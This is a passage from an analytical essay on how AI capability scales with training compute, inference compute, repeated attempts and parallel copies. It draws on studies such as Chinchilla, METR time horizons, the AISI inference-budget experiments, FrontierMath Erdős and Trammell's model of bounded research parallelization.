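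They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, these correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps and one in 1,900. Both models would have scored essentially 100% on a test of single steps, even though GPT-5 could do a task five times as long.

Poor returns on a short test can therefore hide good returns on long work. But whether extra training compute brings good returns still depends on how fast it lowers the error rate. If errors fell in proportion to the avoidable loss, ten times the compute would cut them by 29%, and the tasks a model could complete would be only about 40% longer. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models lasted for many more turns, with no sign of the gains shrinking. However, they tested at most four sizes from each model family and declined to call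 the pattern a scaling law.

The experiments also gave the models the plan and the facts they needed. Reliability lets a system finish longer jobs made of steps it can already do. But if one step in a thousand requires an idea the system cannot have, it cannot finish the job, even if it does the other 999 steps perfectly.

### The choice of scale

Some of the disagreement comes from the units people use. Ord's August 2026 paper uses chess as an example. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, which means their odds of beating that opponent have grown exponentially. Ord sees no agreed way to decide whether to describe this progress as steady or exponential.

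The Chinchilla law can be treated in the same way. The table shows the same predictions, using the original constants, on three scales.

| Training compute | Predicted loss | Times the avoidable loss has halved | Inverse of the avoidable loss (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 0 | 1 |
| × 10 | 1.86 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| × 100 | 1.81 | 1 | 2 |
| × 1,000 | 1.78 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The three columns describe the same models on different scales. The loss falls by less with each tenfold increase in compute. The number of halvings rises by the same amount each time, which is Altman's logarithm. The inverse of the loss grows by the same factor each time, so each tenfold increase adds more to it than the last.

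Published measures of progress differ in the same way. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon rose about sixtyfold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though METR later corrected recent models' figures downward by up to 20%. Over the same period, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, rose from about 126 to 150, or about 10 points a year. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts that model at 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. The time horizon has grown exponentially, while the index has sped up but stayed much closer to a straight line.

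The time horizon is also limited as a measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 16 hours or more, and says its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. Ord compares the horizon to mean time between failures in engineering, which becomes infinite when a machine stops failing. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with original ideas.

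The sixtyfold rise is also far larger than we would expect from training curves. In an essay for Forethought, Ord estimates that compute and better algorithms together multiplied the effective amount of training by about 12 each year. Over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, that is a factor of about 400. If errors had fallen only as fast as the avoidable loss, the horizon would have grown about 2.5-fold. Either errors on real tasks fall much faster than loss does, or most of the gain came from something other than predicting text better, such as training models to reason and giving them more time to do it.

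### How far the curves can be trusted

Chinchilla was several times larger than the largest model in the fit, so the worked example is already an extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the trend in their results curved slightly, and that fitting small models gave different predictions from fitting larger ones. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula describes the original data well but predicts the loss of larger models from smaller ones poorly, and gets worse as the gap in compute grows. *Skaling* (2026) found in one comparison that the formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The paper proposes a different formula, which was much better far outside the fitted range on one selection of training runs but hardly better on another.

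The advice on how to divide compute between parameters and text has held up better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have reproduced it and that it still holds after sizable changes to the data. Developers can therefore rely on the law for the rough balance between parameters and text, but less for predicting how good a very large model will be.

Readers can mistake a bend in the training curve for a failure of scaling. Ord observes that Chinchilla's loss falls more slowly than a power law as compute grows, and regards this as even worse scaling than in 2020. But if a power law levels off at a minimum loss above zero, the curve has to flatten this way, even if the avoidable part of the loss keeps shrinking at the old rate. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a note on Gwern's website, suggests reserving the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than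 the known power laws predict.

#### Running out of text

The scaling law assumes that developers can always find more text of the same kind. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need around 800 trillion tokens, but the indexed web has only about 500 trillion. Whether the web has enough text depends on how the law is fitted to the data. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, one method in the 2022 paper gave a requirement of 292 trillion tokens, which the web could supply, while another, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, gave 1,426 trillion.

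If the amount of text were fixed, making the model larger would shrink only the second term of the formula. The third would stay the same, which would raise the lowest loss the model could reach. Under the original constants, the third term would be about 0.03 for 500 trillion tokens, an eighth of Chinchilla's avoidable loss. If only 15 trillion tokens were good enough to use, it would be about 0.08, or a third. By this formula, a shortage of text would still allow a good deal of improvement over Chinchilla, although newer models have achieved much of it since 2022.

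The calculation doesn't account for what the text is about. Ord points out that some knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on its context, so little of it gets written down. A surgeon's sense of how tissue feels is an example. More web pages would not teach a model such skills, even if its average loss kept falling.

#### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeded, reduces the need for human text but may be much less efficient than ordinary training. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking per answer takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The ratios in his essay *How well does RL scale* imply that matching a hundredfold increase in ordinary training would take about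 a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Developers have managed large increases so far because they started with very little reinforcement learning, and Ord expects further increases of that size to become impractical soon.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind these estimates are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Both points are fair. The estimates come from one company's charts, and a millionfold figure built from several rough conversions could be wrong by a large factor. But the falling cost of today's abilities does not show how much more the next improvement will cost.

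### Why the curves cannot show a stop at human level

The Chinchilla law predicts a model's loss from its parameter count and number of training tokens, using five fitted constants. The formula has no term for human ability, so the extended curve passes smoothly through whatever loss corresponds to human level. It would look the same even if real systems stalled at that point. The models used to fit the law were also far below a skilled professional at most work, so none of the data come from near or above human level.

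For the same reason, the curve cannot show how quickly a system would pass human level. Barak forecasts progress of one school grade a year, and Aschenbrenner forecasts a leap from preschooler to high-school student. Both forecasts depend on a conversion from compute to human ability, which nobody has measured.

Training curves give no reason to expect improvement to stop at human level, so any argument for a stop needs other grounds. The most plausible argument is that models learn from text written by people and might only learn to do what people do. But learning to predict text does not impose that limit, since text records many facts that people had to discover by experiment. A single model also learns from experts in every field, so it could combine knowledge that no one person has. Chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s and have kept improving, and some of the strongest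 later ones learned only by playing against themselves.

Unlike most work, chess has clear rules and a definite winner. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. If so, a system could go far beyond people in mathematics, where software can verify a proof that no human has thought of, while its legal advice or essays stayed close to the level of the people who graded them.

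## What longer thinking and more attempts buy

A developer can get better results from an existing model by using more computing power on a single problem. One copy can think for longer, or many copies can attempt the problem independently and the developer can keep the best result. Longer thinking takes more time unless the copy runs faster, so it is the main use of serial speed. Independent attempts can run side by side without dividing the task, so they are the simplest use of extra copies. The measurements cover only part of a skilled professional's work, mostly mathematics, programming, computer security and exam questions.

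### The curve for repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is 1%, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of five hundred will succeed more than 99% of the time. For any one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks quickly once k is larger than 1/p.

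The success rate across a set of problems rises much more slowly with more attempts, because p differs from one problem to the next. In this made-up example, each of four problems is ten times harder than the one before.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% | 100% |
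| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| Average | 14% | 36% | 61% | 85% | almost 100% |

Each tenfold increase makes the next of the four problems solvable, so the average rises by 22 to 25 points each time until no problems are left. The return is therefore logarithmic on average, although it isn't for any single problem.

Other mixtures of problems give different curves. After k attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with a chance of success per attempt, p, below about 1/k. If the share of problems with a p below x is proportional to xᵇ, the average failure rate falls roughly as k⁻ᵇ, which is a power law. If b is 0.3, halving the failure rate takes ten times as many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes these slow declines to the many problems that a model has only a tiny chance of solving on each attempt.

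The title refers to *Large Language Monkeys*, the 2024 study in which Brown and colleagues had models make up to 10,000 attempts at each mathematics or programming problem. They fitted most of the results with

c ≈ exp(a · kᵇ)

where c is the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, and a and b are negative constants. The fit was less exact than for training curves, and on one set of formal proofs it was poor.

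Their results also show that the problems varied widely in difficulty. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. If it had the same 0.02% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. Its chance on most of the problems must therefore have been far below 0.02%. Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the problems even with 10,000 attempts.

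When a model has a reasonable chance of solving a problem, repeated attempts can make up for a lack of ability. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

### Knowing which attempt is right

These figures assume that someone can recognise a correct answer. Brown and colleagues could check software by running tests, and could check answers to ordinary mathematics problems against an answer key, but nobody has an answer key for an unsolved problem.

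With Llama 3 8B on a set of competition-style mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. The researchers also tested choosing one answer per problem without an answer key, either by taking the most common answer or by using a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the method that improved more went from 40.5% to 41.4% correct.

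Voting fails on hard problems because it picks the most common answer. If the right answer appears in 1% of attempts and a particular wrong one in 30%, more attempts make the wrong answer more certain to be picked.

A checker that makes mistakes has a similar problem. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

p ÷ (p + f(1 − p))

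With f at 1%, an accepted answer is right about half the time when p is 1%, but only 1% of the time when p is 0.01%. More attempts raise the chance that the checker will accept something, but not the chance that what it accepts is right, because the number of attempts does not appear in the formula. To keep accepted answers as reliable on problems where p is a tenth as high, a developer needs a checker that lets through a tenth as many wrong answers.

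In mathematics, a small program can verify each logical step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, so f is close to zero. Few other fields have a checker this reliable. Software tests come closest, but a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong.

### Longer thinking

In 2024, OpenAI published a chart showing that o1's performance improved logarithmically with longer thinking. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since measured much longer runs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 up to 30 million tokens for each attempt at a task, counting everything the model read and wrote. A model could submit answers repeatedly, and it summarised its earlier work when the text became too long to keep in full.

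The table compares the largest token budget testers usually allow with the larger one in the study. The last column puts the gains on a common scale, points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
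| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the budget grew by just over a third. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and gains varied widely between models.

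McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's score as levelled off if, over the last doubling of tokens, it was rising at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. All ten models in an earlier AISI test of short hacking tasks, which allowed 50 million tokens, were also still improving. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off before 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off before 5 million tokens when nobody told them whether their answers were right.

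On that exam, submitting further answers added 25 points when the models learned whether each one was correct and 9 points when they did not. Even the 9 points overstate what a user would gain, because the study counted a question as solved if any submission was right, while a user without the answers would still have to pick one. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

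#### Harder tasks or just longer ones

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that spending per task can rise because the tasks are bigger, just as a person needs more hours for a bigger job. A rise in spending therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model can solve harder puzzles by thinking about them longer.

Some of the AISI results are clearly of this second kind. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions for a week's work. One of its tests, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, raising the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, increased the length of the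 tasks that the best models could do 80% of the time about sevenfold, from about 2 human hours to about 14.

Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. McFadyen and colleagues found that this was mainly because newer models could solve harder tasks and did so more consistently. The newer models used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six benchmarks compared. A test with a small budget will therefore understate how much a new model has improved.

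Thinking longer and trying more often suit different tasks. With the same total number of tokens, separate attempts worked best on exam questions and medical conversations, and worst where a model had to build on changes it had already made to a computer system. If such a job takes 30 million tokens, ten attempts of 3 million each will all stop partway through, so extra copies working independently can't replace speed.

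### Trading training for inference

The earliest careful measurements of how far inference compute can replace training compute are in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), which trained versions of the game-playing program AlphaZero to play the board game Hex. It found a simple relationship between compute used during a game and the training compute it could replace. The result was surprising at first because choosing moves during a game takes so much less compute than training. The substitution probably works because a program choosing a move has to find a good answer for only one position, while training has to improve its play in all of them.

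*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compares several ways to trade training compute against inference compute in language models. As a rule of thumb, a developer could cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference.

A newer estimate falls near the cheap end of that range. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at how many tokens models need to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with a given amount of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens, and models with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (MIRI describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but its own token counts give 14.)

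Inference compute rises less than the number of tokens, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller too. Under compute-optimal training, a tenth of the training compute means about a third of the parameters, so each token takes about a third as much compute. Fourteen times the tokens would then take about 4.5 times the inference compute. In the formula Epoch AI uses for the combined effect of training and inference, this corresponds to an exponent c of about 0.65, somewhat below the value of 1 that Epoch suggests. One benchmark isn't enough to determine c, and many developers no longer follow the compute-optimal rule.

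Whether it is cheaper to spend more on training or on inference depends on the number of tasks, since a developer pays for training once and for inference on every task. Suppose that cutting a training run from $1 billion to $100 million raises the cost of each task from $1 to $4.50. The smaller run then costs less overall up to about 260 million tasks. A developer should therefore spend more on inference to solve a few famous problems, and more on training to run millions of copies on everyday work.

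Brown and colleagues compared actual prices in 2024. Five attempts with the cheap DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the software faults for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. They also found that, with the same amount of computing, a small version of Llama 3 solved more competition-style mathematics problems than a large one, but the large one almost always did better on competitive programming. More attempts can't make up for a weaker model when it has no chance at a problem, as with Pythia on those programming tasks.

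### A test on open problems

All the benchmarks so far consist of tasks that people can do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 conjectures that nobody had proved or disproved by August 2026. Most came from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's questions, picked the conjectures that seemed most interesting and difficult. He included only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Models had to write their proofs in Lean and got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

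OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 under these rules. Four other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all of them it solved 5 of the 68 problems. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Spending about eleven times as much seems to have produced two and a half times as many solutions, but two data points are too few to establish a reliable curve.

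One reason is that attempts in the first run did not stop at $300. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged it at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. Most attempts used $545 to $572, so the run really cost closer to $37,000. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, for $405, but the researchers later excluded it because it had gone over the limit. The first point could therefore be two solutions at $300 per attempt or three at about $550. The software also showed Astra the wrong balance as it worked, which may have changed how it paced itself.

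The later attempts also varied in budget and in the software around the model, and some conjectures got more attempts than others. The total cost includes money spent solving conjectures that had already been solved.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
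| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Astra solved two of the conjectures every time, so repeating them gained nothing. It had a middling chance of solving three others, and extra attempts and larger budgets helped with those. It failed all 172 attempts on the other 56. If its average chance of success per attempt had been as high as 2%, the probability of failing every time would have been only 3%, so its real chance was probably lower, at least with budgets of this size. A few more attempts at each would be unlikely to solve many of them, though thousands might.

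Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the results, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by the end of October, 12 more than Astra had solved in these tests. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The count does not separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more computing, but it does show that Astra's failure to solve a problem did not mean the problem was out of reach for AI.

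Requiring a Lean proof may also leave some successes uncounted, because a model could find the right argument but reach its spending limit before finishing the translation into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI result on another Erdős problem, where the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

Published successes can make a discovery look cheaper than it is. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to solve ten open problems would cost roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 each. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000 under their rules, because they include failed attempts.

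### Problems nobody has solved

Astra is not human-level at every kind of cognitive work, but its results show that an AI system can solve problems that skilled people could not. Conjecture 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, was probably his oldest question still open. Astra disproved it in two of four attempts.

The formula for repeated attempts suggests why a system no better than a good mathematician might manage this. Suppose 50 mathematicians have tried a problem, each with a 1% chance of solving it. The chance that they all failed is 60%. Five hundred attempts by equally able copies would then solve it more than 99% of the time. Many open problems have had few attempts. The mathematician Terence Tao warns in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* (January 2026) that many of the easier Erdős problems had stayed open for decades because hardly anyone had worked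 on them.

But the failure of thousands of experts to solve a problem suggests that each attempt has a very small chance of success. Copies of one model also vary less than a thousand people with different training. Astra's six disproofs of conjecture 74 used three distinct arguments, but its two disproofs of conjecture 1 were essentially the same.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that he worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude for six weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge adapted the strategy from a 1969 proof of a similar statement and credits Claude with the crucial steps. This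 is therefore evidence about a long search by a model under human direction, not about what a model could do alone by making more attempts.

The proof also shows how much depends on the checker. A written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, which nobody could review. Alpöge instead released about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker the next day and had "full confidence" in the proof. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann Hypothesis, but that is much less work than reading the proof.

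Extra inference is therefore most likely to take a human-level system past people on problems where it has some chance of success and can easily test its answers. Proofs meet the second condition almost perfectly. Faster programs and security weaknesses are often easy to test too, because the AI can run the program or try the attack. Medical advice and legal judgments are usually harder to test, and the flat curve on HealthBench is what we would expect if extra thinking gives a model nothing new to check its answer against. AISI likewise expects smaller gains where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable.

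Even in mathematics, these tests use questions that someone has already chosen. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder in his own work to discover which statements are worth proving than to prove them. Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem is interesting, so a system that chose its own questions would have no comparable way to check them.

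## What many copies gain by working together

Copies that attempt the same problem separately don't need to coordinate, because each does the whole job and someone keeps the best result. On a shared project, each copy does a different part, and the parts have to fit together. Adding copies then helps only as far as the work can be divided, and it takes more effort to keep the parts consistent. The formulas below apply to a human-level system that can do all cognitive work, while the experiments cover only a few kinds of work, mainly software, financial analysis and web research.

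### Steps that have to happen in order

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described how sequential steps limit the benefit of extra processors. If a share S of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, and N workers split the rest evenly, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (S + (1 − S)/N)

Suppose a project would take one copy 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours go to steps that must be done one after another, such as settling the design before building starts and fitting the pieces together at the end.

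| Copies | Sequential steps | Shared work | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 900 hours | 1,000 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 100 hours | 90 hours | 190 hours | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 hours | 9 hours | 109 hours | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 hours | 54 minutes | 100.9 hours | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 hours | 3 seconds | just over 100 hours | just under 10 |

Adding copies can never make this project more than ten times faster. One copy running at ten times the speed would do as well as the million copies, because running faster also shortens the steps that must be done in order.

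The law limits how soon copies can finish a given project, but they can still do more work in the same time by taking on a bigger one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with a law John Gustafson proposed in 1988, which assumes that people with more processors take on bigger problems. If the sequential part stays at 100 hours while the rest grows with the workforce, 1,000 copies could get through 900,000 hours of shared work in the original 1,000 hours. This applies to a company translating a whole library, but not to a mathematician whose every step needs the result of the previous one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some problems are serial by nature, however much parallel hardware is available.

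The share S can also change. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies Amdahl's law to scientific progress but calls the analysis simplistic, partly because it holds the bottlenecks fixed. For example, a team might find a way to test two designs at once that it previously had to test one after the other.

### The parallelisation penalty

Amdahl's law treats the shared part of the work as perfectly divisible. The economist Charles Jones allowed for imperfect division in a 1995 model of economic growth. In his equation, which Ord uses as the starting point for recent models of AI research, the effort of n researchers working at the same time is proportional to

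n^λ

where λ (lambda) is at most 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers supply twice the effort. If it is 0.7 they supply 1.6 times as much, and if it is 0.5 they supply 1.4 times as much, so doubling the effort takes four times as many people. This is a power law, so the effort never stops rising.

Part of the penalty comes from duplication. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling everything a factory uses will at least double its output, because the factory can do the same thing twice. Doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, because a second copy of the same paper or blueprint is worth almost nothing.

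The rest comes from coordination. Fred Brooks argued in 1975 that communication within a team grows roughly with the square of its size, because each pair of members may need to talk. Ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form almost 500,000. Managers cut the number of conversations by passing summaries up and down, but summaries leave things out, so people make decisions without information that a colleague already has.

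Published estimates differ on whether λ is below 1. Jones assumes that it is at most 1. Chan and colleagues use an average of 1.40 from historical data on three areas of AI research, which would mean that doubling the researchers multiplies their effort by 2.6. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a working paper on economic growth, criticizes very low values of λ, calling severely diminishing returns to research "empirically questionable".

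The estimates disagree partly because the number of researchers never changes alone in the historical data. Problems get harder and computers get faster over the same years, so a small change in how an analyst accounts for either can change λ a lot. None of these estimates comes from AI copies working together, so the values of 0.7 and 0.5 used here are only illustrations.

### Speed against number

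Speed avoids the penalty. Suppose every member of a team thinks, reads and writes s times as fast, and every program and experiment they wait for also runs s times as fast. The team goes through exactly the same steps as before, including the duplicated work and the meetings, in 1/s of the time. Its effort per day therefore rises by the full factor s:

effort = s × n^λ

Suppose a developer's hardware can run a million copies at human speed, or fewer copies at proportionally higher speed.

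| λ | 1,000,000 copies at human speed | 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 units | 1,000,000 units |
| 0.7 | 16,000 | 63,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 63 | 1,600 |

At λ = 0.5, the fast copies supply ten times as much effort as a larger number of slower copies on the same hardware. If λ were above 1, the slower copies would supply more effort.

The table's figures apply only if speed costs nothing extra, which is false today. The fast modes on sale in April 2026 cost six times as much per token, and a copy running 2.5 times as fast uses 2.5 times as many tokens per hour. Each fast copy therefore costs 15 times as much per hour, and the same money buys a fifteenth as many. At λ = 0.5, the fast group's effort would be 2.5 × √(1/15), or about 0.65 times that of the slower, larger group. At λ = 0.7, it would be only about 0.38 times. At these prices,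 speed would be the better purchase only if λ were below about 0.34.

The table also assumes that when a copy thinks faster, everything it waits for speeds up too. Suppose a human-speed copy spends a tenth of its time waiting for experiments that can't be sped up. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the other nine-tenths to almost nothing, but the copy gets only 9.2 times as much done. At λ = 0.5, the 10,000 fast copies would supply 917 units, slightly less than the million slow copies would.

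*Agent level parallelism*, a post about running simulated minds on computers, argues that waiting need not waste so much computing time. A researcher can plan the next experiment while the current one runs, and a computer can switch to another mind that has useful thinking to do. In the example, each fast copy would use its chips only about 8% of the time. If other copies used the chips the rest of the time, the hardware could support about 121,000 fast copies supplying 3,200 units, while the slow workforce would grow by only a ninth and supply about 1,050. The fast workforce would still supply about three times as much as the slow one, as long as there were enough separate experiments for all the fast copies to run.

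### A ceiling that can rise

For any λ above zero, Jones's formula implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. In July 2026, Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, published *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, which replaces this assumption.

Trammell asks the reader to imagine a robot factory trying to raise its productivity. However many engineers join the team, they will not double productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. His model therefore adds another quantity, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people divide research, carry out the parts at the same time and put the results together. The effective amount of research is the smaller of two numbers:

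effective research = min(R, P)

R is the researchers and equipment available, and P is the most that a developer can use at once with current parallelization technology. If P corresponds to 10,000 copies, a developer gains by going from 1,000 copies to 10,000, but gains nothing more by going to a million. Real teams would probably approach such a limit gradually, so the sharp cut-off is best seen as a simplification.

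Better tools raise P. For instance, a simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes in parallel. Trammell also counts as such a tool the software Anthropic built to coordinate teams of AI agents, which are models that work through a task step by step using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. But finding better ways to divide research is itself research, so it is subject to the same limit.

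No number of chips could avoid the problem in AI research by running every possible experiment at once, an option Trammell considers. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings even if each parameter were a single bit, and light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross the building that stored them all. Researchers therefore have to choose their experiments, and what they learn from one affects which they try next. Each experiment also includes computations that depend on the results of earlier ones. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods shorten an individual experiment.

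What this implies for a very large population of copies depends on how quickly P grows.

| Growth of parallelization technology | Effect on progress once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the research workforce | Same as in the standard models |
| Slower than the workforce, but faster than technology in general | Progress still accelerates without limit, but later |
| Only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than today but does not keep accelerating |

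Trammell does not predict which of these will happen, and he still expects automated research to bring a technological explosion. He argues that a ceiling exists from how research works, not from measurements. He believes a shortage of researchers usually mattered more in the past than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, historical data would show little sign of the ceiling even if it were only slightly above the largest workforce so far. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that researchers have checked the standard formulas only against growth of a few per cent a year.

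To measure the ceiling, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same fixed time to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. A fixed deadline would help to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. His paper, as quoted in an online discussion of the Epoch AI article, also proposes studying the improvements that people have already made to NanoGPT. A large group could have found them all at once if each would have worked without the others, but researchers probably had to find them in order if many helped only in combination with earlier ones.

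The limit applies to a single field or project. Copies that one project cannot use could work on another, or answer questions for millions of customers, without coordinating. The model therefore gives a reason to doubt that a million copies could finish one job a hundred times sooner than 10,000 copies, but little reason to doubt that they could do a million separate jobs.

### Experiments with teams of agents

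Tests of AI agents have so far used groups much too small to find such a ceiling. The most careful comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 2025). It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, alone and in teams of up to four agents, in 260 combinations.

They organised the teams in four ways. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and a program joined their answers. Centralised teams had a coordinating agent that assigned work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, every agent could talk to every other, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct conversation between agents. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave a single agent proportionally more rounds of reasoning, so that its maximum total number of rounds matched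 a team's.

| Task | Score of a single agent | Worst team, relative to a single agent | Best team, relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

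Overall, the teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents. The differences on the command-line tasks and software repairs are uncertain because each combination attempted only 20 of them.

Teams did best on financial analysis because the work divides naturally. To assess a merger, for example, one agent could read news about regulation while another searched company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. A single agent had to go through the sources one at a time and covered less material. Crafting a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and making the object. The teams gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although any agent could see both immediately, and then used their budget on messages.

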